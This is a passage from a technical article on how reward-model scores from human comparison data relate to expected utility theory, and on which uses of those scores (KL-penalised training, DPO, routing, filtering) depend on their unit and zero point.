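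The amount of disagreement also varies between datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a mean value and a spread, using comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Hidden context accounted for 11% of the variance in the fitted values for comparisons of helpfulness, 23% for comparisons of harmlessness and 47% when they mixed the two. A second version of the method gave 37%, 47% and 59%. These figures make equal noise a doubtful assumption even for two datasets from the same company. The fitted spreads can't correct for unequal noise, because the predicted probability depends on the difference between two means divided by their combined spread, so doubling every mean and every spread for one prompt changes no prediction.

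### Which pairs people compare, and how training treats them

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores. When the model is wrong, it affects the scores themselves. Suppose annotators can always tell which of three responses A, B and C is better, but click the wrong button one time in ten. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, because two gaps of 2.2 add up to 4.4, which predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. What the model learns about A and C depends on who was compared with whom:

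| Pairs that annotators compare | Fitted gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| A with C only | 2.2 |
| All three pairs equally often | 3.3 |
| A with B, and B with C | 4.4 |

The gap doubles from the first row to the last without any change in the responses or the annotators. For this reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem about the Borda count assumes that people compare all pairs equally often. But developers usually compare whatever responses their language model produces. If it writes very similar answers to coding prompts and very different ones to medical prompts, that difference alone may give the two tasks different units.

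Training can also widen some score gaps faster than others. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, find that how strongly a comparison changes the network depends on how wrong the current prediction is and how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. For the final layer, this follows from the gradient given earlier. A training step moves W in the direction h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l), and the score gap is the product of W and that difference, so the step widens the gap in proportion to the squared distance between the hidden states. If one pair's hidden states are three times as far apart as another's and the prediction errors are equal, the final layer widens the first pair's gap nine times as fast.

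Xie and colleagues grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the updates still grew with the distance between the two responses' hidden states. On RewardBench, reasoning problems had the smallest distances and received the weakest updates. The small distances are unsurprising, since a correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single character, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have little in common. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each comparison's weight by its distance, relative to a running average. It improved accuracy on reasoning problems by more than 5%.

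If training continued until the loss reached its minimum, the fitted score gaps for pairs with noisy votes would not depend on how fast they grew. Developers usually stop earlier to avoid overfitting, so the gaps for coding pairs may stay too small just because the network learns them more slowly. Xie and colleagues measured the size of the updates and the accuracy of the finished models. Their results make this effect on the unit plausible but don't show how large it is.

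### Whether noise measures importance

There is still a respectable case for measuring value by choice frequencies, going back to Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). If p(w, x) is the probability of choosing w over x, we want a utility function u for which p(w, x) ≥ p(y, z) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z). The second inequality can be rearranged as u(w) − u(y) ≥ u(x) − u(z), so if such a function exists, p(w, y) ≥ p(x, z) whenever p(w, x) ≥ p(y, z). Debreu proved that, conversely, if the probabilities always satisfy this condition and the alternatives are varied enough to produce every intermediate probability, then a suitable u exists and is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The theorem doesn't require the logistic curve or any other particular link function.

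Debreu's condition requires comparisons between all the alternatives. If w and x are medical responses and y and z are programs, then p(w, y) and p(x, z) are probabilities of choosing medical advice over code. Ordinary preference data never contain such comparisons, but they could expose unequal noise. In the case above, λ was 4 for the medical pair and 0.25 for the coding pair, and the true gaps were 0.5 and 2. If the two weaker responses are equally good, Debreu's condition requires people to choose the better medical response over the program with comments at least half the time, because the medical majority is larger. But they would choose it less than half the time, because the program is worth 1.5 points more.

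Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, accept that choice probabilities can yield utility differences but doubt that these differences measure strength of preference. The axioms concern only how often people choose one option over another, so linking frequency to strength requires a further assumption. They raise the same objection to utilities derived from choices between gambles.

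They also distinguish a scale that is cardinal outright from one that is cardinal only within a given format of representation. Bradley-Terry scores are cardinal in the second sense. The medical scores of 0, 1 and 3 represent the votes through differences, and the step from 1 to 3 is twice the step from 0 to 1. The original Bradley-Terry strengths, e raised to these scores, are about 1, 2.7 and 20.1. They represent the same votes through ratios, and their second step is about ten times the first. The votes can't show which scale measures how much better the good response is.

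Whitfill and Slocum use an example to test whether how often people prefer a response reflects how much the difference matters. In one pair, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone chooses the better response in both pairs. If the share is 99% in each, the fitted gap is 4.6 in each, and the reward model assigns the same value to correcting a typo as to preventing a medical error.

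The votes fail to reveal the difference between the two pairs partly because there are too few of them. A hundred annotators have a 37% chance of voting unanimously even if the true share is 99%, so a unanimous vote hardly distinguishes a gap of 4.6 from a much larger one. But the medical majority might not turn out to be 99.99% even with enough votes, because more votes would only measure more exactly how often people slip up, and people may slip up equally often on both pairs. The spelling mistake is easy to see but matters little, so in the model it combines a large λ with a small difference in u.

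Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people say they would pay for better responses don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than the example is, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair and doesn't restrict how gaps vary between pairs.

How often annotators choose one response over another is a better guide to the importance of the difference when all the differences are about equally easy to see, as they may be among several summaries of the same post. Across tasks, the mismatch can be worse than in Whitfill and Slocum's example. Suppose the dangerous advice is subtle, and only 60% of annotators choose the accurate response. The fitted score gap falls to 0.4, while the gap for the spelling mistake is still 4.6, so a policy trained on these scores earns about eleven times as much reward for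 fixing the spelling as for fixing the advice.

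## What expected utility theory says about a shared scale

Votes between accurate and dangerous health advice measure how often people notice the difference, and only indirectly how much they care about it. Expected utility theory instead measures value by the risks a person would accept to get one outcome rather than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in the 1940s. Their theorem shows which features of a set of scores are arbitrary and what kind of judgement would put several prompts on one scale.

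### The axioms and the standard gamble

The theory starts from preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, so a policy's behaviour on one prompt is already a lottery over responses. Suppose the preferences belong to the developer, which is also how Whitfill and Slocum prefer to read them. Write p ≽ q if she finds lottery p at least as good as q, and p ∼ q if she is indifferent. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q means playing p with probability α and q otherwise. The axioms are:

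- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α above 0 and up to 1.

Independence attracted the most scepticism at first. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the axiom with a weighted coin toss in which tails wins chocolate. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should want heads to win an apple rather than a banana, however the coin is weighted.

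The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σy p(y)·u(y) ≥ Σy q(y)·u(y)

A second function u' ranks all lotteries the same way if and only if u' = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* constructs u from a standard gamble, a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. In the medical example, the developer would choose between the middling response for certain and a policy that gives the good response with probability t and the poor one otherwise. She takes the gamble at t = 1 and refuses it at t = 0. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some t in between, and independence implies that there is only one such t, because a higher chance of the good response is always better. If she is indifferent at t = 0.8,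 the poor response gets a utility of 0, the middling one 0.8 and the good one 1.

For each outcome y, let t(y) be the probability of the best outcome that makes the standard gamble exactly as good as y. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery p with its standard gamble without changing how good p is. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the best has probability Σy p(y)·t(y). The better of two lotteries has the larger sum, so u = t meets the theorem's requirement.

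The same gamble proves uniqueness. Let u' be any other function whose average ranks lotteries correctly. Since y is as good as its standard gamble, the two must have the same average:

u'(y) = t(y)·u'(best) + (1 − t(y))·u'(worst) = [u'(best) − u'(worst)]·t(y) + u'(worst)

The bracketed term is positive and doesn't depend on y, so it is the factor a, and u'(worst) is the constant b. Conversely, multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant changes every lottery's average in the same way, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

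Denti's *Expected Utility* (2015) gives a version that works with any two outcomes of unequal value as reference points, so a developer can extend the scale later. If a new medical response is better than the good one, she compares getting the good response for certain with a gamble between the new response and the poor one. If the two options are equally good when the gamble has an 80% chance of giving the new response, that response has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25, on a scale where the poor response is 0 and the good one is 1.

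These utilities are cardinal. Replacing u with its square root keeps the order of the three medical responses but raises the middling one from 0.8 to about 0.89. A policy that gives the good response 85% of the time and the poor one 15% of the time averages 0.85 on either scale. That is better than the middling response under u but worse under the square root, so the two functions describe different preferences.

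### Separate gambles leave separate scales

Suppose the developer, asked the same question about the coding prompt, is indifferent between the program that fails on lists of even length and a coin flip between the good program and the poor one. Then the poor program has a utility of 0, the program that fails on even-length lists has 0.5, and the good program has 1.

Each series of gambles involves only one prompt, so the theorem applies to each prompt separately, and a and b can differ between prompts. If u(x, y) fits all her answers, so does a(x)·u(x, y) + b(x), for any positive a(x) and any b(x). Both scales run from 0 to 1 only because we set the poor response to 0 and the good response to 1 on each.

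Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, makes the same point about people's well-being. Separate rankings of lotteries give each person a cardinal scale, but they don't determine how one person's unit compares with another's. She calls such a quantity individually cardinal, and co-cardinal if there is also a standard for comparing differences in well-being across people. Averaging rewards over prompts requires a co-cardinal scale, on which differences in reward can be compared across prompts.

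Choices between gambles over responses to the same prompt therefore improve on votes only by measuring differences in utility without relying on noise in people's choices. They still don't determine how a difference on one prompt compares with a difference on another.

### Judging whole policies

To join the two scales, the developer has to judge a trade between prompts. Suppose half of all incoming prompts are the medical one and half are the coding one. She can have policy M, which gives the good medical response and the middling program, or policy C, which gives the middling medical response and the good program. Suppose she is indifferent between them. If a_m and a_c are the medical and coding units, then

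½·a_m·1 + ½·a_c·0.5 = ½·a_m·0.8 + ½·a_c·1

so 0.2·a_m = 0.5·a_c, and the medical unit is 2.5 times the coding unit. The step from middling to good covers a fifth of the medical range and half of the coding range. If both steps are worth the same, the whole medical range must be worth 2.5 times as much as the whole coding range.

Bowling and colleagues use this device to express sizes of differences purely as preferences. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if an even lottery over A and D is as good as an even lottery over B and C. If the first difference is α times as large as the second, A and B each have probability 1/(1 + α) in their lotteries, and C and D have the remaining probability. In the example, if coding prompts were 2.5 times as common as medical ones, the developer should be indifferent between raising the medical response from poor to good and doing the same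 for the program. One answer to such a comparison sets the ratio of the units, and further answers can test that ratio.

With thousands of prompts, this pairwise procedure generalises to preferences over whole policies. A developer can mix two policies prompt by prompt, so that the mixture απ₁ + (1 − α)π₂ gives response y to prompt x with probability α·π₁(y|x) + (1 − α)·π₂(y|x). The four axioms can therefore be stated for policies too. If they hold, each policy has a value V that is linear in mixtures. This is the mixture space theorem, which generalises the result above and appears in class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

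Linearity is enough to split V into one term per prompt. Take any fixed policy ρ. Let π_m be the policy that copies π on the medical prompt and ρ on the coding prompt, and let π_c be the policy that does the reverse. An even mixture of π_m and π_c behaves on each prompt like π half the time and like ρ half the time, and so does an even mixture of π and ρ. They are the same policy, so

V(π_m) + V(π_c) = V(π) + V(ρ), and hence V(π) = V(π_m) + V(π_c) − V(ρ)

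The first term on the right depends only on how π answers the medical prompt, the second only on how it answers the coding prompt, and the third is a constant. Each of the first two is linear in the response probabilities. The same argument works for any finite number of prompts and gives

V(π) = Σx Σy π(y|x)·v(x, y)

Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences over policies have this form if and only if they satisfy the four axioms.

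They also prove how much of v is arbitrary. Suppose v and v' both rank all policies correctly. By the uniqueness argument above, V' must equal a·V plus a constant. Now change one response to one prompt from y to y'. V changes by v(x, y') − v(x, y), and V' changes by a times as much. The same a applies on every prompt, so

v'(x, y) = a·v(x, y) + b(x)

All prompts now share one unit of reward, but a different constant can still be added to the rewards for each prompt. Every policy has to answer every prompt, so these constants don't affect how policies compare. A shared unit is therefore enough for a training run that mixes medical and coding rewards.

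A drawback of the derivation is that it treats mixtures of policies as identical whenever they give each prompt the same response probabilities. Suppose one coin toss chooses between a policy that is good at both medicine and code and a policy that is poor at both, while another chooses between a policy that is good only at medicine and one that is good only at code. The derivation treats the two tosses as identical. A developer who dreads releasing a model that fails at both tasks would prefer the second toss, and no sum over prompts can represent her preference.

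Judging whole policies is also hard. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two commercial models. For one experiment, they constructed two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could compare them directly. Preferences over policies determine preferences within a prompt, since one response is better than another if swapping it in improves any policy. The reverse does not hold, because two developers can agree on every gamble within every prompt and still rank policies differently if they weight the prompts differently. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem for ordinal data rests on this possibility.

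### Lotteries over prompts as well as responses

The constants b(x) matter when scores have to rank a medical response against a program, as in a filter. Preferences over policies can't determine these constants, because a policy controls the responses but not the prompts. If a share μ(x) of prompts are x, a policy is a lottery that gives the pair (x, y) probability μ(x)·π(y|x), so every policy gives the medical prompt the same total probability.

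Suppose instead that the developer has preferences over all lotteries on prompt-response pairs, including lotteries that make medical prompts more or less likely. The outcomes are now the pairs, so applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem once to the whole set gives a utility u(x, y). This utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation with the same constants a and b for every prompt.

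In the example, one more answer from the developer is enough to put the two tasks on a shared scale. Suppose the developer is indifferent between two situations. In one, a user asks the coding question and gets the good program. In the other, a user asks the medical question and has a 60% chance of getting the good response and a 40% chance of getting the poor one. If the poor medical response is worth 0 and the good one is worth 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, so the good program is also worth 1.5.

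| Response | Gambles within each prompt | Plus the choice between policies | Plus a lottery across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, poor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical, middling | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medical, good | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coding, poor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coding, middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Coding, good | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the first column, only comparisons within a prompt are meaningful. In the second, differences in reward can also be compared across the two prompts, but the zeros are still set by convention. The third column is the only one where we can say that the middling medical response (2.0) ranks above the good program (1.5).

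The meaning of that ranking depends on the question the developer answered. She compared events, each consisting of a question and a response. If she would rather nobody asked a chatbot about drug interactions, she may rank even a perfect medical answer below a mediocre program. Her utilities would be correct but useless for picking well-written responses. A developer who wants to filter a dataset should instead ask for preferences about which examples to keep for training. The theorem applies to any preferences that satisfy the axioms, so the relevance of the resulting zero point depends on which choice those preferences were about.

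Bowling and colleagues fix the last free constant by convention. Their outcomes are histories of an agent's interaction with its environment, and they assign a utility of zero to the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. A developer could likewise add the outcome "no question arrives" to the prompt-response pairs and assign it a utility of zero. This works because both prompts share that reference outcome. Setting a separate zero for each prompt, such as at its poor response, would leave the offset between prompts undetermined.

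### Frequency and stakes

The formula for V contains no prompt probabilities, so v(x, y) must include them. If a share μ(x) of prompts are x, and response y is worth u(x, y) when x arrives, then v(x, y) equals μ(x)·u(x, y), apart from the free constants. We can infer only this product from preferences over policies, not μ(x) and u(x, y) separately.

In the example, the developer knew that both prompts were equally likely. Suppose she had instead compared policies by how they would do in ordinary use, without anyone fixing the mix, and that v again had a range 2.5 times as large on the medical prompt as on the coding prompt. Several explanations would fit:

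| Share of medical prompts | Worth of the medical range, relative to coding |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 in 7 | 1 |

All three rows imply the same ranking of policies.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. A person chooses an act without knowing which state of the world will occur, and the act yields a lottery over prizes in each state. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the mathematics is identical if prompts are treated as states, policies as acts and responses as prizes. Economists usually assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, which lets them separate a person's probabilities from her values. This assumption clearly fails for prompts, since a correct median function is worth nothing to someone who asked about ibuprofen.

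*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) proposed a way round this. Besides her actual preferences, the person states what she would prefer if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities, and a further axiom requires the two sets of preferences to be consistent. The two sets together determine both the probabilities and the state-dependent utilities. In the example, the instruction to treat both prompts as equally likely supplied the hypothetical probabilities.

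Developers can often count prompts in their usage logs, so they may not need the hypothetical question to learn the frequencies. But they need to avoid counting frequency twice, because the training objective averages rewards over prompts and so already weights each prompt by its share μ(x) of the training data. For the average reward to agree with V, the reward should be v(x, y) divided by μ(x), apart from a constant for each prompt. In the first row of the table, for example, the developer wants medicine to count for 2.5 times as much as coding. If one training prompt in six is medical and she uses v itself as the reward, the medical range gets a weight of 2.5 × 1/6 and the coding range 1 × 5/6, so coding counts for twice as much as medicine.

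### Harsanyi's theorem, with tasks for persons

So far, one developer has judged whole policies. A company might prefer to start from separate rankings, one for each task, and ask what any reasonable overall ranking has to look like. The economist John Harsanyi answered this question for a society of persons in 1955. As Greaves states his aggregation theorem, it has three conditions, given here for tasks:

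1. The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking for each task.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every task, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better for some task, it is strictly better overall. (This is the Pareto condition.)

The overall ranking therefore has a utility of the form V = Σk w_k·U_k + c, where U_k is the utility for task k and every weight w_k is positive.

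The reasoning is short when a developer can improve each task without affecting the others. By the Pareto condition, two policies with the same U_k on every task are equally good overall, so V depends only on the task utilities. Mixing two policies mixes their task utilities and their overall values in the same proportions, so V is linear in the task utilities. Each weight is positive because raising one U_k alone must raise V.

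Unlike the formula for policies, the theorem also covers several rankings of the same response, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It then implies a constant rate of exchange between the two utilities. This supports adding scores only if the scores are those utilities, and the theorem doesn't show that Bradley-Terry scores are. Someone who shares Wang and colleagues' preference for a response that does well on both properties, even when the log odds add up to a tie, may still satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, but her utilities would not be log odds.

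The theorem gives a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying the medical utility by ten and dividing its weight by ten gives the same V. A company that already has an overall ranking can work out the weights from it, as the developer did when she set the medical unit at 2.5, but a company that has only the task rankings learns only that it needs some positive weights. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's results as support for "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this point. She notes that some later versions of the theorem add an axiom of anonymity, intended to make the weights equal. That axiom has moral appeal when applied to persons, but applied to tasks it would mean that medicine and coding are interchangeable, which a developer has no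 reason to believe.

The theorem also takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. If the medical team and the coding team disagree about how often each kind of prompt will arrive, combining their preferences is much harder. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane studied two people who each maximise expected utility with their own probabilities. They found that a compromise can maximise expected utility and keep every preference the two people share only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities may vary with the state.

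Another objection, made by Amartya Sen and later by Weymark, is that Harsanyi showed only that overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which need not be amounts of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen regarded even the more informative of Harsanyi's two theorems as "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to endorse the criticism without examining it further.

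The medical prompt illustrates the objection. The developer may consider the middling response exactly halfway in quality between the poor one and the good one, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But she is cautious about drug advice and won't accept more than a 20% risk of the poor response for a chance at the good one, so the middling response has a utility of 0.8. Both numbers keep the three responses in the same order, and no axiom makes 0.8 the true measure of quality.

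Harsanyi replied that it would be odd to choose policies by a sum of utilities and then refuse to call those utilities welfare, and he described the refusal as camouflage. Greaves makes a better argument for his position, suggesting that the word "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give it one, and the dispute is largely about words. Another reply, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, draws on the formal theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that this reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it answers the normative question.

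For training a policy, Harsanyi's position is stronger, whatever "well-being" means. If the developer used her quality scale as the reward, with the middling response at 0.5, a policy with a 60% chance of the good response and a 40% chance of the poor one would average 0.6. Training would then prefer that policy to the middling response, although she rejects any gamble with less than an 80% chance of success. Because training maximises an average, it needs the scale whose averages match her choices. Sen's objection does apply to a company that reports scores on that scale as amounts of quality, for instance by claiming that medical advice has improved twice as much as code.

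### Comparison data contain no gambles

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert writes that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting a single reward, and that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for human annotators. Even if they all did, the theorem would not apply to a reward model's scores, because it starts from preferences between lotteries, whereas annotators choose between two definite responses. Consistent choices of that kind reveal only an order, so anything else in the Bradley-Terry scores comes from noise in the choices.

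The two kinds of score can disagree sharply without anyone being irrational. Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores from the first example (0, 1 and 3 for the medical responses; 2, 4 and 5 for the programs) fit the votes, and the gambles came out as above:

| Improvement | Bradley-Terry gap | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, poor to middling | 1 | 2.0 |
| Medical, middling to good | 2 | 0.5 |
| Coding, poor to middling | 2 | 0.5 |
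| Coding, middling to good | 1 | 0.5 |

Training on the Bradley-Terry scores gives twice as much weight to repairing the poor program as to repairing the poor medical response, whereas the developer's own preferences give four times as much weight to repairing the medical response. This mismatch can arise even if she voted in the comparisons herself. The missing caveat about blood-pressure tablets is easy to overlook, so the vote is close, but once she has noticed the omission she would accept very little risk of getting the response without it.

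To equate the two scales, a developer has to assume that the value u in the random-utility model is the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility of a response given its prompt, and that λ is the same for every prompt. The fitted scores then share a common unit, with an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Preferences over policies could determine no more than this, after allowing for how often each prompt occurs. Comparison data would then be enough to average rewards across prompts, but still not to rank a program against medical advice.

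A developer can check the two parts of this assumption separately. The first part is that, within a prompt, the log odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in utility. If this holds, votes and gambles must place the middling response at the same point between poor and good. In the example, votes put the middling medical response a third of the way up and gambles put it at 0.8, while the figures for the middling program are two thirds and 0.5, so the first part fails for both prompts. One standard gamble per prompt is enough for a first check, so even a small sample of gambles would tell a developer more about this part than another thousand ordinary votes. The second part is that λ is equal across prompts, which a developer can test with a few choices between policies like M and C.

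If the same model also applies to choices between lotteries, it can be checked in another way. Suppose 88% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and they are then told that, whichever they choose, there is an even chance that the user will see a third response, C, instead. This halves the expected difference in utility, so the log odds should fall from 2 to 1 and the majority from 88% to 73%. Annotators might equally ignore C, since it is common to both options, and split 88 to 12 again. That would be consistent with the independence axiom, which concerns only the direction of the preference, but it would be evidence that their votes measure how easily they can tell A from B.

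## Which decisions depend on the zero point and the unit

Comparison data don't determine the constant b(x) for any prompt, and they determine the factor a(x) only if annotators are equally noisy on all prompts. A developer who wants the best of 16 responses to one prompt can ignore both, since neither changes the order of the responses. Training a policy with a KL penalty depends on a(x), because the size of a score gap affects how far the policy moves.

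### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, the penalised objective is

Σy π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x))

Suppose the policy can set its response probabilities separately on each prompt, so that only the penalty holds it back. The best policy is then π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), or in full

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σy π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

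Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels π0 and leaves

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The policy π affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π*.

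The effect of the scores is easier to see in the odds of one response against another:

π*(y|x) / π*(y'|x) = [π0(y|x) / π0(y'|x)] · exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y')) / β)

Training multiplies the starting odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between their scores. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better one by about ten.

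Adding b(x) to both scores leaves the gap, and therefore the policy, unchanged. Multiplying both scores by a(x) multiplies the gap by a(x), which has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by a(x). So a prompt with a larger unit has, in effect, a weaker penalty. If β is 1 and two responses that start out equally likely have a gap of 1, the trained policy gives the better one 73% of the time, and doubling the unit raises this to 88%.

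When annotation noise differs between prompts, the trained policy can improve less than its total KL divergence from π0 would allow. In the earlier example, careful annotators produced a gap of 2.0 on the medical prompt and hurried annotators a gap of 0.5 on the coding prompt, although the two improvements were equally valuable. Starting from even odds with β = 1, the trained policy gives the better response 88% of the time on the medical prompt and 62% on the coding prompt, with KL divergences of 0.33 and 0.03. With the same total divergence, a policy could give the better response 79% of the time on both prompts, compared with the trained policy's average of 75%.

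Because b(x) adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, it also leaves the ranking of all other policies unchanged. It is therefore harmless even if the network can't represent π* or training stops early. A large b(x) does make updates from a small sample of responses noisier, which is one reason training algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the mean score of several responses to the same prompt.

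This assumes that the objective uses the scores as they are. Wang and colleagues warn that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to b(x). Suppose a developer caps rewards at 4 to discourage extreme behaviour. Two medical responses scored 3 and 1 keep their gap of 2. If the reward model had happened to score the same responses 7 and 5, both would be capped at 4, and the reward would no longer favour the better one.

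### Equivalent rewards in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for r in terms of π*, a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as the method's key idea. Substituting that formula into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(y chosen over y' | x) = σ(β·log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x)) − β·log(π(y'|x) / π0(y'|x)))

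The term β·log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This avoids having to compute Z(x), an infeasible sum over every possible response. Training then adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts two reward functions in the same equivalence class if they differ only by a function of the prompt, written b(x) here. Rewards in the same class predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, so a developer who only wants that policy can use any of them. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the DPO paper's main theorem, that every class contains a reward of the form β·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)).

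For that reward, Z(x) is the sum of the policy's probabilities, so it equals 1 on every prompt, which fixes the zero point. Scores A and B from the earlier table ranked the same four responses differently. But if β is 1 and both responses to each prompt start out equally likely, DPO's formula turns both sets into the same scores: 0.57 and −1.43 for the medical responses, and 0.22 and −0.28 for the programs.

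The zero point of these scores is a kind of average quality of the starting model's own responses to each prompt, so equal scores on different prompts can stand for different levels of quality. If the starting model writes excellent programs but gives poor medical advice, a score of zero means an excellent program on one prompt and poor advice on the other.

Changing a reward's unit puts it in a different equivalence class. The rewards r and 2r have different optimal policies, so unequal noise affects DPO as much as it affects a method with a separate reward model. In the example, DPO also ends at 88% and 62%.

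### What each use requires

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares data sources and tasks by their invariances, the changes to a reward function that don't affect the data or the result of the task. A data source is sufficient for a task if every change that doesn't affect the data also doesn't affect the result of the task. The table applies this test to common uses of reward scores.

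| Use | What the scores have to get right | Shared unit | Shared zero point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n responses to one prompt | Order within the prompt | No | No |
| Training a policy that can give the best response to every prompt, with no penalty | Order within each prompt | No | No |
| Training a policy limited by a KL penalty or by its capacity | Size of gaps across prompts | Yes | No |
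| Routing a limited number of prompts to a more expensive model | Size of gaps across prompts | Yes | No |
| Filtering a dataset by overall score | Levels across prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Applying one score threshold to all prompts | Levels across prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Training on conversations whose later prompts depend on earlier responses | Gaps and levels across prompts | Yes | Yes |

**Routing** prompts between models can depend on the unit when the budget is limited. In the first example, the middling and good responses score 1 and 3 on the medical prompt and 4 and 5 on the coding prompt. Suppose a cheap model gives the middling response to each prompt, an expensive model gives the good one, and the developer can afford one call to the expensive model. The expensive model gains 2 on the medical prompt and 1 on the coding prompt, so the developer sends it the medical prompt. Adding any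 b(x) leaves these gains unchanged, but multiplying the coding scores by three raises the coding gain to 3, so the developer would send the coding prompt instead. If the developer could afford both calls and cared only about quality, they would need to know only the order of the responses within each prompt.

Now suppose the router follows a threshold rule and uses the expensive model whenever the cheap model's response scores below 2. The medical prompt goes to the expensive model because the cheap model's response scores 1, while the coding prompt stays with the cheap model because its response scores 4. Adding 4 to every medical score would keep both prompts with the cheap model. The same kind of shift can change which responses are flagged by a rule that sends low-scoring ones for human review.

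Conversations differ from single prompts because the policy influences which prompts it receives. Suppose a full answer about ibuprofen scores 3, and the user then moves on to the coding question, where the policy can earn 5. A vague answer scores 1, and the user asks a follow-up question, where the policy can earn 2. The totals are 8 and 3, so the full answer is better. If we add 6 to every score on the follow-up question, no comparison between responses to that question changes, but the vague answer's total rises to 9. The policy would then learn to be vague to get the follow-up question. Annotators can prevent this by comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt, because the only free constant is then the one for the opening prompt, which those conversations share.

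Multiplying all scores on all prompts by the same number is harmless in most of these uses. The exceptions are a threshold set in advance and a KL penalty with a fixed β. Developers usually try several values of β, as Wang and colleagues did, which compensates for a factor common to all prompts but not for factors that differ between prompts.

### When a policy cannot improve every prompt

If a policy could give its best response to every prompt, it would not matter whether medical advice is more important than code. In practice, prompts have to be traded off against each other for two reasons. First, Whitfill and Slocum point out that the KL penalty is equivalent to choosing the best policy within a fixed distance of the starting model, so the more the policy diverges on medical prompts, the less it can diverge on coding prompts. Second, the same weights produce the responses to all prompts,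 so an update that improves one response can make another worse.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the choice with two models and three prompts. On one prompt, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, but anyone who accepts these values should choose model A.

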